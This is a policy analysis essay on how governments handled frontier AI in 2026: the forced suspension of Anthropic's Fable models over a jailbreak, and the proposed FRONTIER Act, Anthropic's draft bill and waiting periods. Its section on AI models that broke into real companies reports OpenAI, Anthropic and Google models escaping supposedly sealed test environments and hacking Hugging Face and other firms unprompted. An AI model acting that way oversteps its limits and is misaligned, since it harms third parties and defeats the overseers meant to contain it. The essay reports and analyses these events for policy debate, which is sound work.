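Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the slightly weaker claim that Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected.

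Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, raised the alarm after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

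The administration was already uneasy. After officials approved the list of 111 organisations, Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it ended the company's access soon after the government asked. The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release.

On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and at one point gave it 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m.,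 less than two days after Jassy's call, it had shut off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it because the company put its consumer product ahead of safety. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order issued ten days earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), although that order was voluntary.

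Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and says that Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. The company later reported that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to play the problem down. But it showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, and she also thought the government's response was out of proportion. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at CAISI, the government's testing office, agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the government's specialists were less worried than the officials who issued the order.

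The dispute ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had said in *AI #173* that such a fix was impossible without making the model worse at programming, since a model that can repair code can also find its flaws. He was partly right, because the new filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted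 partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### Readiness or improvised power?

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get a licence, immediately and without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so officials already had a fast procedure that they could apply to a different target.

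The legal basis for this was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised, as with rented chips, that remote use was not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access had passed only the House.

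The main legal question is whether someone who uses a model receives the technology behind it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users probably do not, because they get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the department has said that possible access alone does not count. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought there was at least a plausible legal basis. Charlie Bullock, who had read it, said it was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, but now that the controls are gone, a court may never settle the question.

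Supporters of the order can point to its speed. A new law might have taken years, but officials stopped the models in under two days and reversed the decision in less than three weeks. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, going 18 days without Fable would have been a minor loss by comparison.

However, acting fast is useful only if officials can judge the warning. CAISI could have helped them, but the White House had reportedly just curbed its work, prompting the Office of Senator Budd (2026) to write a letter defending CAISI. The order also restricted use by foreigners rather than dangerous uses. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital would have lost access.

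The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. There was one in this case because both models ran on computers that Anthropic could cut off from its users. The same letter would have achieved little against a model whose weights were already public.

The order also had drawbacks abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that it taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised that people could use it across borders. Z.ai must have started building the model before the order, so the release is better evidence of good marketing than of lasting damage. But foreign customers had just seen that they could lose access to an American model in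 an evening, without warning.

The shutdown may also make companies less candid. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a developer that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model might now hesitate to tell the administration. Amazon's warning led the government to shut down the main product of a company in which Amazon had invested billions. Governments had learned about Mythos because Anthropic volunteered the information, so discouraging such warnings could do more harm than losing one model for a few weeks.

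Officials seem to have improvised far more than they relied on preparation. Disclosure laws played no part, and the voluntary review process was only ten days old and not yet running. Officials needed a statutory power to suspend a model for a limited time, based on evidence that the developer could see and challenge. Anthropic says it supports such a power. New powers do invite overuse, but in June officials went too far, or at least acted without clear authority, under laws that Congress had written for other purposes.

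### AI models that broke into real companies

On 16 July Hugging Face reported that someone had used AI to breach its systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it during a test (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

Other developers then checked their own tests. The Center for AI Safety describes how Anthropic discovered that several of its models had hacked into companies from supposedly sealed environments. Anthropic had disclosed four such cases by 9 September, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Meta found a case in August, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Leicht also mentions attacks that Anthropic's models launched from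 inside the test environments of a government tester, Britain's AI Security Institute.

No American frontier AI law clearly required the developers to tell the public about the incidents. SB 53, the only one of the three state laws that was in force, defines reportable incidents narrowly, and any report would have gone to the state in confidence. Its deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident, so the law could not have required earlier reports of the cases that Anthropic noticed only when it went looking.

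The first federal response was mild. On 23 July a White House official said that the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation (Reuters, 2026, *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*). Members of Congress proposed bills that would let federal authorities halt AI models and would require independent security audits. On 4 August the administration met AI companies to discuss its finished framework for voluntary testing, while Senate Democrats complained that its approach to AI was unclear (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference in August that the June order had tried to avoid being regulatory (CyberScoop, 2026). The administration then refused to publish the framework. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* observes that, with so much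 hidden, the public had little basis for judging it.

Even if every developer took part, the voluntary process might not prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. A developer may ask whether a model under development is covered, but the government gets its 30 days of access before a planned release. The pre-release model involved in that attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. The June order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which does not easily fit a case in which nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face.

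OpenAI took the most immediate safety measures itself. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine what had happened. In August it said that another model, Astra, might be the first to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, and it paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security standards. These were substantial steps, but no American regulator had required them or could easily have checked them. California sued OpenAI under older, more general laws almost four months after the company's disclosure.

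The European Commission had stronger powers but used them slowly. It could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they tested and contained their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. By then, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission had not announced any finding.

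Legal uncertainty may be one reason for caution. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests of this kind, and OpenAI's statement that it never meant to release the prototype could support that argument. If they are right, the Commission can take a dangerous model off the European market but has little control over what a developer does with it in its laboratory.

Chip controls and labour data were irrelevant to these incidents, and SB 53 contributed little that the public could see. The AI Act was more useful because it gave European officials a basis for demanding answers. Neither American nor European officials had undisputed power to inspect a developer's tests and stop unsafe ones before a model broke out. American law also did not clearly require developers to look for such break-ins and report them promptly, including those that hurt nobody.

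## Measures proposed to go beyond transparency, chip controls and data

Proposals to give American officials more power over AI developers range from outside testing before release to a permanent ban on the most capable systems. Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### Anthropic's June proposal

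In the essay that called existing policies "not enough", Amodei also proposed that governments treat frontier models like aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. An outside body would test each model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release.

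Amodei would let officials block AI only for these four risks, and would add protections against political favouritism. A general power to block "unsafe" AI could let officials punish a company for its chatbot's opinions.

Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also wants the criteria to be reviewed every year and eventually to use capability tests instead of compute. Developers would have six months after the rules took effect to hire an independent evaluator.

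The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers know a good deal about why planes crash, while AI researchers can't yet say which test results would show that a model is safe. A decision to block a model would therefore depend partly on officials' judgement. A power to block releases would also not have covered the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face attack a month later.

### The FRONTIER Act

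On 23 July, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors say they want a single national standard focused on the largest developers. The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

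Like the state laws, the bill would require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, but it would add licensed verifiers and emergency orders. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. Unlike Illinois's auditors, this verifier would also judge whether the company's safety framework was good enough.

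*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would cover models that a company uses only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. But its standard for precautions is vague. A company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that faster medical research justifies great risk.

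If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then challenge it in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. This would make it harder to repeat the June order against Fable 5, although officials might still find another justification, such as espionage.

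The bill would also fill a gap in SB 53. Under the official summary's definition, a developer would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if it hurt nobody. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack if the models were large enough. However, the bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. According to the account Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave in December, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less computation than that, so the bill would not have covered them.

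If Congress passed the act on 1 January 2027, verifiers might not begin their assessments until mid-2028. The under secretary would have until 30 June 2027 to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive before then, in 2027. The emergency power doesn't appear to depend on the licensing rules, so officials could use it much sooner, but without the verifiers who are supposed to warn them.

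Staffing could also be a problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, lists the new office's duties, which would include writing rules, licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and advising on emergency orders. Fees from developers would pay only for a company register. An earlier draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

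Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make a company fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026). As the bill is written, a verifier could report for months that a company's safeguards were inadequate without giving the secretary grounds for an emergency order.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a rival bill, would allow intervention even later, letting the secretary of homeland security issue emergency orders after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The secretary would act through CISA, the cybersecurity agency that still lacked access to Claude Mythos Preview two weeks after its launch.

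### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

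Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

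Under the draft bill, evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies they judged would pay them. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, though he called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Bullock's suggestion that even people who care about safety might want weaker emergency powers if they don't trust the president to use them fairly.

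Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced its best models offline in June. But the FRONTIER Act's time limits and hearings seem to be better protection, because they would let officials act first in a real emergency and make them defend the decision soon afterwards. Anthropic's draft does improve on the House bill by having better security rules and by covering automated research and models that escape containment.

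Six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out five principles for legislation that went well beyond his company's draft.

| | Anthropic's June framework | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Amodei's principles (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Testing by an agency or authorised private groups | Annual audits, plus licensed verifiers at the largest developers | Evaluators who certify themselves | Testing by an agency or licensed groups, plus evaluators inside companies |
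| Grounds for blocking a model | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk from three causes | Unacceptable risk, or high capability without the required safeguards |
| Who decides | The government | Commerce secretary, with court review | A federal judge | A government agency |
| Can officials stop training or internal use? | Proposal concerns releases | Yes | Yes, with a court order | Yes |
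| State laws | Override only with a strong federal law | Overrides state rules on three subjects | Overrides similar rules and limits states' power to suspend models | States mostly free to go further |

Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care normally requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It can cover new dangers without a new statute, but companies may not know exactly what it requires until a court decides.

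### State laws and lawsuits

The preemption dispute is partly about who could correct a federal mistake. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, but lets state attorneys general receive federal reports and enforce the federal rules. The under secretary could update some requirements without waiting for Congress.

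Anthropic's draft would override similar state laws without giving the Commerce Department power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. If the law proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen it. The draft also appeared to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would leave the public less protected than under existing law.

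It was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that the June framework had opposed preemption unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the preemption language because it was "not precise enough". In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. His November essay says a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed.

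He also wants to keep tort liability, under which people can sue a company whose carelessness harms them. Mowshowitz quotes and supports his view that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from such suits, and that suits alone can't ensure safety. One reason is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws, so suits like California's against OpenAI could probably continue. But it would make verifiers largely immune from suit unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. A verifier that carelessly approved a dangerous model might therefore lose its licence without having to compensate the victims.

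In October 2025, before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that ordinary liability and mandatory transparency would be enough for the next few years. He proposed a three-year "learning period" during which states could not pass certain kinds of AI law. He thought people still disagreed too deeply about what AI was and should become. That was a reasonable argument for gathering evidence first, but Claude Mythos and the Hugging Face attack have since provided some of that evidence. Three years is also a long time to restrict state legislation if capabilities are doubling every few months.

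### Evaluators inside AI companies

A government that can block a model still needs to know when to do so. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called on frontier companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would examine training as well as finished models, report incidents, and check whether a company kept its safety promises. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside large banks.

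Anthropic then gave six METR employees this kind of access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026. The company can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. This is an improvement on METR's October review of the risk report, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

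OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and can publish its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Redactions can still leave readers with little to examine, as METR's heavily redacted November study of Anthropic showed. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, partly because even well-meaning companies have valuable secrets to protect. The voluntary agreements also depend on each company's continued consent. A law could at least let officials see what the public can't. The FRONTIER Act would send verifiers' reports straight to the government and require the verifiers to describe any significant limits on their access.

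Critics on the right say these arrangements let Anthropic choose its own regulators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, more than twice what the Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI. An evaluator paid that much has an obvious reason not to offend its client, so the objection is a good argument for public funding or for letting the government assign evaluators.

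The magazine's claim that regulation would stifle new companies is less convincing when applied to these bills. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and Anthropic's June framework also exempts small firms. A company just over the threshold would still find the rules more burdensome than OpenAI would.

### Waiting periods

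Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would not be allowed to use it to improve the capabilities of later models. An agency could lengthen the wait. During that time, researchers could study the new model while continuing their other work with older ones.

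Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and says the extra time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

These delays are modest. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), though his median forecasts are very uncertain.

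| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He thinks postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day wait. Even if AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, his illustrative figure, the waits would total only 84 days.

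A few months could still help if a government used them. In the earlier example, the government had 14 months before the danger and a law would take 12 to 36 months, so it had about an 8% chance of acting in time. Five more months would raise that to about 29%. A waiting period is also easy to shorten or abolish, so it closes off few later choices. Its main weakness is that somebody has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable and check that researchers aren't using the newest one.

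### Limits on capability

Amodei's fifth principle would have an agency such as CAISI set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each one. The agency could then block the training or use of any model that crossed a threshold without those safeguards, even if no catastrophe was imminent, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). For example, a model able to run a large cyberattack by itself might need much stronger monitoring before its developer could use it.

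Lifland supports letting the government block models but doubts that capability thresholds are the best way to slow development. Researchers can't yet measure risk well enough to avoid disputes over whether a company's safeguards are adequate. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials would not have to judge each model under a cap, but they would need to know how companies were using their chips. The cap would also restrict harmless research, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it.

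On the day Amodei published his principles, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal. The Next Web reported that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that these limits would change over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity is fairly simple to calculate, but Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without improving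 its predictions. Kaplan's objection is persuasive because successive Claude Sonnet models became more capable while their text prediction barely changed.

Any voluntary limit would also be fragile. Amodei notes that antitrust law may prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down unless the government helps. A company can drop a promise it made alone. Calvin complained that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

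### Pauses and bans

Some critics think these measures are too weak. Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

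Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Much of the disagreement is about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, partly because researchers have so much to study in current models. Lifland thinks the research will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone could not last long enough. If he is right, none of the domestic bills would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

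A temporary halt to AI development could preserve options, because governments could allow development later but might be unable to undo the creation of an AI they could not control. This works only if other countries stop too, and people who might have benefited from new medicines would lose out in the meantime. A permanent ban would give up more, because it would stay in force until a legislature repealed it, even if researchers solved the safety problems.

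The evidence on whether China would cooperate is mixed. Hot Air, which strongly opposes Amodei's plan, reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to his September call for a slowdown by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Hot Air also doubts that Chinese companies would ever admit Western auditors. But Amodei's November essay notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than a treaty, but it gives the two governments a basis for further cooperation.

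### Pacing and the technology to verify it

The July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories argued that companies were close to fully automating this research and that doing so would be dangerous. They wanted governments to have the option of slowing it down, but did not demand an immediate slowdown.

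The Institute for Progress found some evidence for the first claim but thought the other two relied more on qualitative arguments. It also considered "pacing" too vague and proposed an if-then version. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, protection against AI-enabled attacks, or useful products.

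People who disagree about the future could accept such a rule, because it would impose little burden if research never sped up enough to reach a threshold. AI might still keep improving much faster than it does today, which would disappoint anyone who wanted a long pause. The institute has not settled where to set the thresholds or how strong the incentives should be. Incentives may not be enough for a company that expects to win a race by automating its research.

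Checking compliance would also be difficult. Suppose an agreement limited each developer to using 20% of its chips for automated research. Inspectors could count the chips, but a chip helping a customer write software may look much like one helping to design the next model. Examining the programs might reveal trade secrets or model weights, so inspectors would need a way to confirm what kind of work the chips were doing without seeing everything else.

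The institute wants CAISI and the industry to form a consortium to develop this technology. It recommends hardware for testing, prize competitions, research programmes at two federal agencies and a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without another country's cooperation.

Verification research keeps options open because domestic limits and an agreement with China could both depend on it, yet it doesn't restrict developers or commit governments to a slowdown. If nobody ever agrees to limit AI, governments will have spent some money on tools they may not need. Officials could also use those tools to watch ordinary computing, so the rules on what inspectors may see matter as much as the technology. But if governments start this research only after agreeing to slow down, they will have to trust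 one another until the tools are ready.
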